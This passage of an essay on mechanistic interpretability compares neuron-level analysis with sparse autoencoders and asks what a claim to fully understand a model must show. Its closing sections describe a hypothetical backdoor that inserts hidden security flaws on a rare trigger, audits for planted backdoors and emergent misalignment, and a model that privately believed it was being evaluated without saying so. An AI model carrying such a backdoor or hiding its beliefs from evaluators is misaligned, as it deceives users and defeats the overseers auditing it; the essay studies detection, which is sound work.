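Without layer necessity, a community could seem sufficient merely because its layers hardly affected the prediction.

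Shilov and colleagues found 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20% of passages. They left these neurons in place in both the sufficiency and layer necessity tests, so a community cannot pass because of them alone. But the model needs slightly more neurons than the community contains.

### Six neurons after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". It includes six neurons in six different layers, between layers 2 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested these neurons on 8,000 passages ending in "an", without first checking whether the community was active on those passages.

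| What they removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All MLP neurons except the four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| All MLP neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers could perform almost all the computation that these layers perform after "an". Removing six specific neurons made the model continue "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential", while removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions.

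Oddly, removing six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons. Presumably some of the others make words like "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

The six neurons do not determine the word "essential" by themselves. The experiment left all the attention layers, the other 26 MLP layers and the processing of earlier words intact. Those parts can supply the meaning of the sentence, while the six neurons ensure that the word fits "an". The result explains only what six layers contribute to the prediction.

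To see how the six neurons contribute, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 passages where the community had passed the tests, with the other neurons in those layers removed. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six. Keeping only the layer 14 neuron reduced it to 0.68, and adding the layer 5 neuron reduced it to 0.07, almost as low as with all six. But removing any single neuron from the full group, including the one in layer 14, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07.

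A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that none of the six mattered. The feature is still easy to find in this case, because one of its neurons has a large effect when it works alone. If a thousand neurons shared the feature equally, none would stand out, whether it was removed or worked alone.

Some communities lack such backups. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

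### One in ten passages

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities of neurons. Some of them close brackets or complete common phrases such as "each other". A group of 42 neurons helps the model multiply, and without it the model completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

Together, the communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new passages, four or more layers' contributions on 8.7%, and twelve or more on 3.3%. When Shilov and colleagues limited each community to 16 neurons, the communities still explained at least one layer's contribution on about 6.7% of passages.

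The researchers tried many communities and many sets of layers, so some would pass the tests by luck. To estimate how many, they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer and repeated the tests, in a smaller run that used one million passages to find communities. The shuffled groups explained about 3% of passages, compared with about 10% for the real ones. Some shuffled groups may have passed because they contained neurons that have a large effect on their own. Still, most of the real communities' coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together.

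The same run also tested communities built, without gradients, from the neurons that fired most strongly. These explained only about 2.7% of passages, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. Firing strongly is evidently a poor guide to influence. *RACE* (2026) points to one reason, which is that other neurons can cancel what a neuron adds. If one neuron adds (3, 4) to the residual stream and another adds (2, −4), the total is (5, 0), because the second numbers cancel even though they are large. The removal tests ranked neurons by activation, so they may have kept many neurons that contributed little and overestimated how many a model needs.

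### The other nine passages

The passages that no community explains might depend on distributed features, but there are more ordinary explanations. The sufficiency test requires a single community to account for a layer's contribution. Suppose that after "She peeled an", the same layers signal both that the next word starts with a vowel and that it names a fruit. If each signal comes from its own small group of readable neurons, keeping only one group will remove the other's contribution, and both groups will fail the test.

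The search also looked only at the last token of each passage. When the model completes "2+5=", some neurons may register the 2 and the 5 where they occur, and others may add them at the equals sign. Shilov and colleagues could find only those at the equals sign. At each setting, their algorithm placed every neuron in a single community, although a neuron might work with several. Rare behaviours might not have appeared often enough to form a community. For these reasons, they say that small groups of neurons could explain more of the model's behaviour than their coverage indicates.

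They did, however, leave out the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons, even on a single passage, which hints at more distributed computation. These layers make the final changes to the prediction, so they would be a good place to look for features that don't appear in any single neuron.

The explained passages are also mostly of a few kinds. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the communities found with one search setting. Together, these communities explained at most 5.7% of passages. Common phrases accounted for 31% of those explained passages, formatting for 19%, and retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, copying and factual recall, for only 2.9%, or less than 0.2% of all the passages tested. The labels may be inaccurate, but the results clearly provide much more evidence about phrases and grammar than about knowledge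 or reasoning.

### Addition with 28 neurons

Some groups of neurons jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026), as described by Shilov and colleagues, identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers in base 10. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions about hours, weekdays and months. To find the month four months after September, for instance, it would add 9 and 4 as it would in an ordinary sum.

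The 28 neurons fall into groups that follow periodic patterns in the numbers, with a different period for each group. Such patterns can identify a number together. Suppose one group indicates whether the sum is odd (a period of 2) and another indicates the sum's remainder after dividing by 5. An odd sum with a remainder of 2 must end in 7. Neither group represents "ends in 7", and an accurate description of any one neuron would not include it.

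Feucht and colleagues found the group by first learning which directions in the model's activations affected the answers to arithmetic questions, then picking the neurons whose output weights pointed along those directions. Researchers can describe the feature in terms of neurons, but in this case they needed the directions to know which neurons to read together.

Shilov and colleagues checked their method against the 28 neurons. The 40 neurons in layer 18 that it ranked as most influential for ordinary addition included 17 of the 28. It did better on weekdays, recovering 14 of the 15 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified for that task. Ranking individual neurons can therefore find much of a shared feature when only a few dozen neurons carry it. That the method missed 11 neurons for addition suggests it would find a smaller share of a feature spread across more neurons.

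### What a neuron writes

Circuit tests can show that a group of neurons matters without showing what each neuron contributes. Shone and Dunlap approach this by studying what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most researchers have studied what makes it fire. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the input text determines only the strength and sign of what the neuron adds.

Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change to each number in one vector changes each number in a later vector. The lens averages many of these tables into one matrix per layer, which turns a residual-stream vector into a list of the words that the vector makes more likely.

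This showed them that the "John" neuron adds the same word in both of its contexts. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or less. That figure concerns only what neurons contribute, so many neurons could still fire on unrelated text. It suggests that much of what looks like polysemanticity in a neuron's inputs disappears in its output.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of the positions the lens averages over are very noisy and make the result worse. Their revised version mostly discards these positions and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The lens is also designed to find concepts that a model could put into words, so it may miss a neuron's contribution that is hard to name, such as a slight adjustment that another layer uses.

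More importantly, a list of the words a neuron promotes most would not show a feature spread thinly across many neurons. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 neurons carries about 0.03 of a feature. If a neuron's output vector points mainly towards "John" and only slightly towards that feature, the lens will show "John". All 1,000 neurons could each appear to represent a single concept while together adding the feature to the residual stream at full strength.

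Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the meaning of a neuron's output vector depends on the layer. Earlier research had suggested that models represent the same concept differently in different layers, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 14. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same in most layers. This makes a group like the six "an" neurons easier to understand, because neurons in different layers can have outputs that point in the same direction and add up.

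Shone and Dunlap's third result is that the model's recall of facts usually survives changes to a few neurons. They conclude that the model recalls facts by several routes, and that these routes are interpretable because the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. The redundancy among the "an" neurons is a small example of why changing one neuron may have no effect.

However, people can more easily see a connection between neurons and a fact when they already know the fact. A stricter test would show a judge only the neurons' descriptions and ask which of several similar facts the model was recalling. For the capital of Australia, neurons for "Australia", "capital" and "city" would be relevant but would not distinguish Canberra from Sydney. If judges could not make such distinctions, the model's answer might depend on a pattern across the neurons that their descriptions leave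 out.

### From chosen tasks to the rest of behaviour

These studies refute the strongest case against neurons, which is that neuron axes are no better than arbitrary ones. If that were true, a few hundred neurons could not control verb agreement, and six could not replace 86,000 after "an". The rest of the model may work differently.

The successful tasks are mostly ones where theory predicts neuron-aligned features. In the toy models, common and important features got their own neurons, while rare ones shared neurons. Verb agreement matters in almost every sentence, and "an" is one of the most common words in English. Shilov and colleagues likewise speculate that models reserve small groups of neurons for frequent computations with precise answers, although they note that their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily. A fact about an obscure person is much more likely to be a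 distributed feature, but few of the tests involved anything so rare.

The tests also measure only part of a prediction. About 200 neurons can determine which of two verb forms a model predicts, whereas the largest OLMo model in the removal test by inneratom-ai needed about 105,000 per token to keep its loss low. These figures come from different models and different ways of removing neurons, but most of the gap probably arises because the loss depends on the probability of every possible next word, while the verb test compares only two. If a prediction combined 100 choices, each made by its own circuit of 200 neurons, it would involve up to 20,000 neurons, all of which might be readable. The results therefore don't prove either that features are distributed or that the larger total consists of many small circuits like the one for verbs.

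Some of the circuits may also be less meaningful than they look. The warning by Méloux and colleagues about networks with random weights also applies to causal analyses. In the replication of the weight-sparse transformers, the search found a working circuit for a nonsense task. The shuffled communities help guard against this problem, and the Dallas example would benefit from a similar safeguard.

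The unexplained passages would be the best place to look for distributed features. For each passage, researchers could remove all the neurons from the model, then restore them one by one in order of their influence on the prediction. If restoring a few hundred neurons recovered the prediction, the passage would probably depend on small groups that the search had failed to separate. If it took tens of thousands, either many readable neurons each contributed a little or they jointly carried features that none of them showed individually. To distinguish these two cases, researchers would need to identify candidate directions across those neurons and remove the activity along each one.

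## Whether learned features recover what neurons miss

If a model represents a feature as a direction across many neurons, researchers can look for that direction instead of studying neurons individually. They usually do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have found features that are barely visible in individual neurons, such as one for Arabic script. To recover everything that neurons miss, SAEs would also have to account for the rest of the activations without adding features that the model doesn't use.

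### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each learned feature is present in a vector of activations x, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild x. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline,

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where z lists the features' strengths, E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Because z is much longer than x, the SAE can represent more features than x has dimensions. Training minimises

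‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once.

The two neurons that mixed "French" and "dog" show why the penalty helps. A French passage that doesn't mention a dog activates both neurons at 0.71. Describing these activations along the neuron axes takes a total strength of 1.41, but describing them along the "French" direction takes 1, so the penalty is lower for that direction. When both features are present, the activations are 0 and 1.41, and the penalty is lower for the neuron axes, which take a total strength of 1.41, while the feature directions take 2. An SAE is therefore more likely to find the real features if they seldom occur together.

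The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature with a true strength of 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.2z is lowest when the estimated strength z is 0.9. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a "TopK" SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

Most large SAEs are trained on the residual stream rather than on MLP neurons. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, and partly because they believe that models often spread a feature across several layers, whose outputs the stream adds up.

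### What the reconstruction leaves out

To see how much an SAE misses, researchers replace the model's activations x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and measure the loss. When Gao and colleagues did this with a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

A more common measure makes the damage from the same SAE look small because it compares that damage with the effect of setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. But zeroing the residual stream leaves a model with almost nothing to work from. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 nats to 12, for example, an SAE that recovered 98.2% of the difference would still add 0.18 nats, or 9% of the original loss.

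This error is large compared with those in the removal tests. If loss falls with compute as C^(−0.05), as in the earlier illustration, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss about 12% higher. Deleting most of the weak activations in Qwen raised its loss by 2.9%. The models and interventions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a researcher who switches from neurons to SAE features can lose more of the model's computation than one who ignores weak activations.

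Larger SAEs have less reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues fit the trend much better by assuming that some error would remain at any size. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They tried to predict the error vector, x − x̂, from the activation x with a linear map, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. If an SAE merely lacks a feature that lies along some direction, the map can read that feature from x and predict the error its absence causes. The map explained about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs.

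The other half may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, the part the map could not predict stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features was held fixed. A second SAE trained on this nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the linear part, and its features were harder to describe. Yet the nonlinear part matters to the model's predictions, because when Engels and colleagues added it back to the SAE's output, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the part's size.

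The nonlinear part of the SAE's error doesn't prove that the model uses some exotic kind of feature, because the SAE also helps determine the error. For example, it may choose the wrong features for a given token. Engels and colleagues tested this with a slower and more accurate method of choosing among the same directions. This barely reduced the nonlinear part, but the directions themselves could still be wrong.

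One proposal is that the missing part describes how features combine. In a small study of OpenLLaMA-3B, Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, added terms for combinations of features to an SAE and trained everything together, which reduced reconstruction error by 41%. However, the linear terms alone reduced the disturbance to the model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding the interaction terms increased that reduction only to 51.9%. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from giving the SAE more ways to add up ordinary features.

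### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Even when features are ordinary directions, an SAE may not learn them all. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features. They checked the five most active features for each concept, so they may have missed some. Several features together could also represent a borough that has no feature of its own, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

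A concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if it appeared at least about once per N tokens, where N is the number of features that ever became active. The largest SAE had about 12 million such features, so it should include many concepts that appear once in a million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE would need about a billion active features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They think their list of features may be orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did.

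Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found many rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features were present in 6% of examples and others in only a few per million. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

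The two results are compatible because common features contribute most to the average. By a rough calculation from the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of the variation. An SAE can therefore get a respectable score while missing thousands of features.

This seriously limits how well SAEs can find features that neuron-level analysis misses. In theory, rare features are the most likely to share neurons, but they are also the ones an SAE is least likely to learn.

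### Splitting and absorption

The features in an SAE depend on its size. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a 1-million-feature SAE, two in a 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in a 34-million-feature SAE. Researchers call this feature splitting. Because of it, an SAE does not reveal how many features the model has, though each of the eleven may be accurate, since a city has many aspects.

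Absorption is more troublesome, because it makes a feature look simpler than it is. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" correctly. Another feature fires on "short" instead, and its direction includes a small component of "starts with S". This second feature fires about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so the small component adds roughly the usual amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the "short" feature no longer helped the model name the first letter.

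The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Using both features on the word "short" adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, but a single feature that points halfway between them can produce the same vector at a strength of 1.41, which adds only 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE loses no accuracy. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss in a simple case like this, and they found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

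Absorption can mislead a researcher much as a neuron's top passages can. Every passage that activates the "starts with S" feature fits its description, so a researcher who reads only those passages won't see the S words on which it fails to fire. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters most when researchers rely on a feature to track something like bias or deception. A feature that fires on most deceptive text might not fire on one kind of deception.

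### Readable features without learned computation

People and models often find SAE features easier to describe than neurons, but this alone doesn't show that the features are part of the model's computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A judge model read descriptions of the SAEs' features and tried to identify which tokens activated them. In many cases, especially in larger models, it did nearly as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

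An SAE can find features even in a random network, probably because text already has a sparse structure. Such a network still gives each token a consistent vector, so the SAE can find a feature for the token "dog" even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. But Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while those in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens.

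This makes some of the evidence for hidden features look weaker. Arabic script is a property of individual tokens, so an SAE might well find a feature for it in a random network. Two random networks might even yield matching features, since both would receive the same text. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, which is better evidence for it.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In some of their SAEs, the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values. In others, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs:

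| Test | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

SAEs in the last kind of baseline could still learn a good deal, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature completely unrelated to that start. But the results show that good scores on the standard tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

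A learned feature can point in the right direction and still lack the right causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that, in toy models whose features were known, 9% of the features recovered by an excellent SAE were causally inert, compared with 77% for a poor one. Some of the inert features matched the true directions almost perfectly.

In language models, researchers often test a feature's effects by steering, which means forcing the feature to a high value and checking whether the model starts writing about the matching topic. A 2025 benchmark called AxBench found that SAEs steered worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels were partly to blame. They labelled each feature by comparing when it fired with the topic tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer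 sites. With these labels, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than asking the model to mention the topic.

This shows that some SAE features do have an effect. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site, so the result doesn't show that an SAE has a usable feature for any given concept. Steering also shows only that amplifying a direction can influence the output. Researchers have to remove the direction to learn whether the model depends on it in ordinary text.

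### Features that need more than one direction

SAEs are built on the assumption that each feature lies along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions. They count a feature as irreducibly multidimensional if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Map position would not qualify if latitude and longitude varied independently, and dog breed would not qualify if each breed had its own direction and only one could be present at a time.

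GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. The days are about 51 degrees apart, so "three days later" corresponds to a turn of about 154 degrees. No single direction can represent this circle. For example, a direction that points at Monday gives Monday a value of 1 but gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, about 0.62. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use such circles to answer questions like what day comes two days after Monday.

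An SAE could describe the circle with two axes, but most days would then need two active features, so the sparsity penalty favours a separate feature for each day. A researcher could use those features to identify which day the text mentions, but their descriptions would not reveal that the days form a circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions and examining each group as a whole.

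Separate features may describe weekdays better than they first appeared to. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the points between neighbouring days. They moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Moving from Wednesday towards Thursday barely changed the model's predicted departure time for a train, while moving in a different direction shifted it by one or two hours. In natural text, the activations also clustered around the seven days.

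The order of the days could still matter for arithmetic. But Gupta and colleagues note that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using that circle to compute, so the shape alone does not show which description is right. Researchers would need to repeat these tests for other concepts.

### Groups of neurons as features

An alternative to SAEs is to build features out of the model's own neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, record a layer's neuron activations on many tokens in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximate it as

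A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a list of neuron weights. The entries of Y give the strength of each feature on each token and cannot be negative, so features can only add to the total. The method also sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero.

Suppose a "Monday" feature has weights of 2, 1 and 0 on three neurons, and a "Tuesday" feature has weights of 2, 0 and 1. Activations of 4, 2 and 0 then represent "Monday" at strength 2. The first neuron is active for both days, and the other two distinguish them. Shafran and colleagues found this pattern for real weekdays, whose features share a core group of neurons and differ in a few others.

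On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than SAE features or directions computed from labelled examples did. They detected concepts about as well as published SAEs. They also did better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data, but Shafran and colleagues suspect that more tuning would have helped those SAEs.

The features are easier to connect to the model than an SAE's are. Each one is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and multiplying it by the layer's output matrix gives what that combination adds to the residual stream. But the method learned only 100 to 400 features per layer, far too few for a complete account. Dropping the small weights is also risky for finding thinly spread features. A feature spread evenly over thousands of neurons could lose most of its strength, although one with 27 main neurons, like the one for Arabic,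 might remain largely intact.

### An exact description or a gathered one

A list of all of a layer's neuron activations leaves nothing out, and no learned dictionary has matched that completeness. But an essential feature may appear in the list only as a thousand small numbers. An SAE can represent that feature as one large number, because its training objective doesn't penalize a direction that spans a thousand neurons more than a direction along one.

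A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) accepts some reconstruction error, as well as some features that may reflect the SAE's training more than the model. Many researchers add the error back to the SAE's output, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the model's computation stays exact until they change a feature. However, the error contains whatever the SAE missed, which nobody has explained and which may include the rare features that were also hard to see in the neurons.

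The two descriptions are more useful together than alone. An SAE trained on MLP activations can suggest a direction, which researchers can test by removing the activity along it from the original activations, as with the Arabic feature. This test involves no reconstruction, so its result doesn't depend on the rest of the dictionary being sound. However, the SAE can't provide a direction to test for a feature it never learned.

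## What a claim of full understanding must show

Both a list of neuron descriptions and a learned dictionary can omit features that a model uses. How much an omission matters depends on what researchers claim. When they say they understand a model, they may mean that they can describe many of its neurons, that they have explained one of its behaviours, that they have accounted for nearly all of its loss, or that it contains no dangerous mechanism. These claims require very different evidence.

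Even a careful definition of understanding can allow several different standards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely. A researcher who used three neurons to filter spam would satisfy the part about practical goals, but predicting a large language model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs is far harder.

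### Describing neurons and explaining a behaviour

A random sample can support the claim that many neurons have accurate descriptions, because the claim is about a proportion. If the descriptions of 900 out of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons pass a good test, the true share is probably within about two percentage points of 90%, however many neurons the model has. The 100 failures are already counted in that estimate, so they do not refute the claim.

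Tigges and colleagues make a claim of this kind about the strong firings of neurons in one model. Cammarata claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This second claim covers many more models but is still about neurons.

To explain a behaviour, researchers also have to know how the parts of the model work together. Suppose a model replies in whatever language the user writes in. A researcher could describe its "French" and "German" neurons accurately without knowing whether the model uses them to set the language of its reply. To find out, the researcher has to change the neurons' activations and see whether the reply changes language, then check that no other part of the model can set the language without them.

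Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. A failed test can be hard to interpret because the error may be in either of the first two steps. If removing the "French" neuron does not have the predicted effect, perhaps it should have been described as a "Romance languages" neuron. Or perhaps the model represents French across hundreds of neurons, and this one should not have been treated as a separate part.

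Models can also solve problems in ways that people would not think to test. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An explanation based on fins and scales could have passed every test on such photographs but failed on a picture of a fish in water.

Researchers can correctly explain one behaviour of a model without knowing anything about the rest of it, but they must first know that the behaviour exists.

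### Accounting for the loss

A claim to have accounted for nearly all of the loss covers everything the model does on ordinary text, with each behaviour weighted by how often it matters. The removal tests show which activations a model needs, but they do not establish this broader claim, because they leave the strongest activations in place whether or not anyone can explain them.

A proper test would replace the activations of every neuron in every layer with values predicted from the neurons' descriptions, then measure the loss. In their simulation test, Tigges and colleagues did this only for individual neurons at high activations. Replacing all the neurons at once would be much harder, because each layer would receive the errors of the layers before it.

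Current methods are far from passing such a test. The neuron communities in Llama explained a single layer's contribution on only about a tenth of passages, and inserting a sparse autoencoder at a single point reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that researchers who want to study circuits of learned features need autoencoders in several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

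He also warns that an autoencoder could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat.

Suppose a model has a million features, and each lowers the loss by an amount inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most useful feature contributes a tenth as much as the first. The most useful half then provide 95% of the total benefit, and the most useful tenth provide 84%. Real features do not contribute independently, and nobody knows how quickly their usefulness declines. But if the decline is similar, researchers could account for 95% of the benefit and still have half a million features to find.

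### Ruling out a dangerous mechanism

Suppose a model writes code with a hidden security flaw whenever the prompt names a particular software project, which happens in one prompt in a million.

The behaviour would hardly affect the average loss. If deleting the mechanism raised the loss by 5 nats on every token of the affected text, and that text made up a millionth of the total, the average would rise by 0.000005 nats. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, the 2.9% rise from deleting weak activations would be more than 11,000 times as large. Deleting the mechanism could even leave the loss unchanged or lower it, because researchers usually measure loss on existing text, and a mechanism for inserting flaws may not help a model predict code that people wrote.

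The neuron descriptions could easily omit it too. In a sample of ten million prompts, the project's name would appear in about ten. Suppose the mechanism relies on a neuron that fires strongly on the names of software projects in general, which appear in 1% of the prompts, or 100,000. Someone who described the neuron after reading 20 of these at random would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing the project's name. The resulting description, "names of software projects", would be accurate. A reader could use it to predict correctly that the neuron fires on the trigger, but not what the model does next.

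Ordinary testing would probably miss the behaviour as well. A developer who tried 100,000 random prompts would have about a 10% chance of including the trigger at least once. For a 95% chance, they would need about three million prompts, and would still have to notice the flaw in the code. An attacker who knew the name could include it in every prompt.

This example doesn't require a distributed feature. If the model recognised the project's name through a faint pattern across a thousand neurons, the trigger would be even harder to find, because someone who saw the right prompts might still notice nothing unusual in any one neuron.

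A single missed feature can therefore falsify a claim that no dangerous mechanism is present, while a claim about the loss can tolerate many. Researchers could miss thousands of features and still account for 95% of what lowers the loss, but if one of those features belongs to a dangerous mechanism, the claim of safety is false. Researchers who make that claim need a reason to think their list of features is complete, and good descriptions of the features on it don't show that. Elhage and colleagues had this problem in mind when they warned that SoLU could give researchers a false sense of understanding all the features.

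A complete list of parts might not be enough either. A model needs to recognise project names to discuss software, and to know what a security flaw looks like to help people fix one. Each ability is harmless on its own, and the danger comes from a connection between them, which a list of parts would not show.

Researchers would not need to describe everything if they could prove that the undescribed part changes the model's output by at most a small amount on every input. That part then could not contain the mechanism in the example. A small average error does not prove this, because an average of 0.001 nats could mean an error of 0.001 on every prompt, or an error of 10 on one prompt in 10,000 and none on the rest.

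### What auditors have done with neurons

Partial knowledge of neurons can still help people find dangerous mechanisms. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons in open models to detect harmful text, steer a model's behaviour and find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into it.

The detectors needed no further training or labelled examples, but they usually did less well than trained classifiers. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and the words that the J-lens associated with their outputs. Such a detector could help a developer who is worried about a new kind of harm and has no examples of it yet, though somebody must think of the harm before looking for matching neurons.

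To steer the models, Shone and Dunlap added the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream. A neuron normally adds its vector only in certain contexts, but a researcher can add it in any context, and they describe the vector as a steering vector that the context switches on. Adding these vectors changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, which is good evidence that later layers respond to the directions of single neurons' output vectors. It doesn't show that a model relies only on such directions, because a distributed feature could steer it just as well.

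The audits come closest to the problem of the rare trigger. Shone and Dunlap used models with three kinds of trained behaviour:

- **Backdoors.** The model behaves differently when a trigger appears in the prompt, as in the example of the software project.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.
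- **Subliminal learning.** A model acquires a trait from text that another model wrote, although the text has no evident connection to the trait.

Researchers compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model. They used the differences to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that look for that behaviour in the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

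Working from the weights has a great advantage over reading passages, because a backdoor changes the weights even if its rare trigger never appears in the auditor's text. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training. An auditor with good descriptions of the original model's neurons may therefore not have to start again with each finetuned version.

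But the comparison needs an earlier version of the model as a reference, and it cannot reveal a problem that both versions share. Behaviours that researchers plant may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Narrow finetuning often leaves clear traces in a model's activations, and mixing ordinary text into the training data can remove most of these traces.

Success at finding planted behaviours is also weak evidence about how many an auditor would miss. An auditor who found ten out of ten could still have a miss rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1%, the auditor would need to find about 300 out of 300.

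Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a test that finds no hazardous knowledge can be misleading.

An audit can also succeed without using neurons as units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a residual-stream vector into a written description and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with these descriptions did better than those without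 them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true ones, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Because this approach succeeded, useful audits are weak evidence for any particular way of dividing up a model. An auditor needs a good lead to test separately, and that lead can come from a neuron, a learned direction or a paragraph of text.

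### The choice of text

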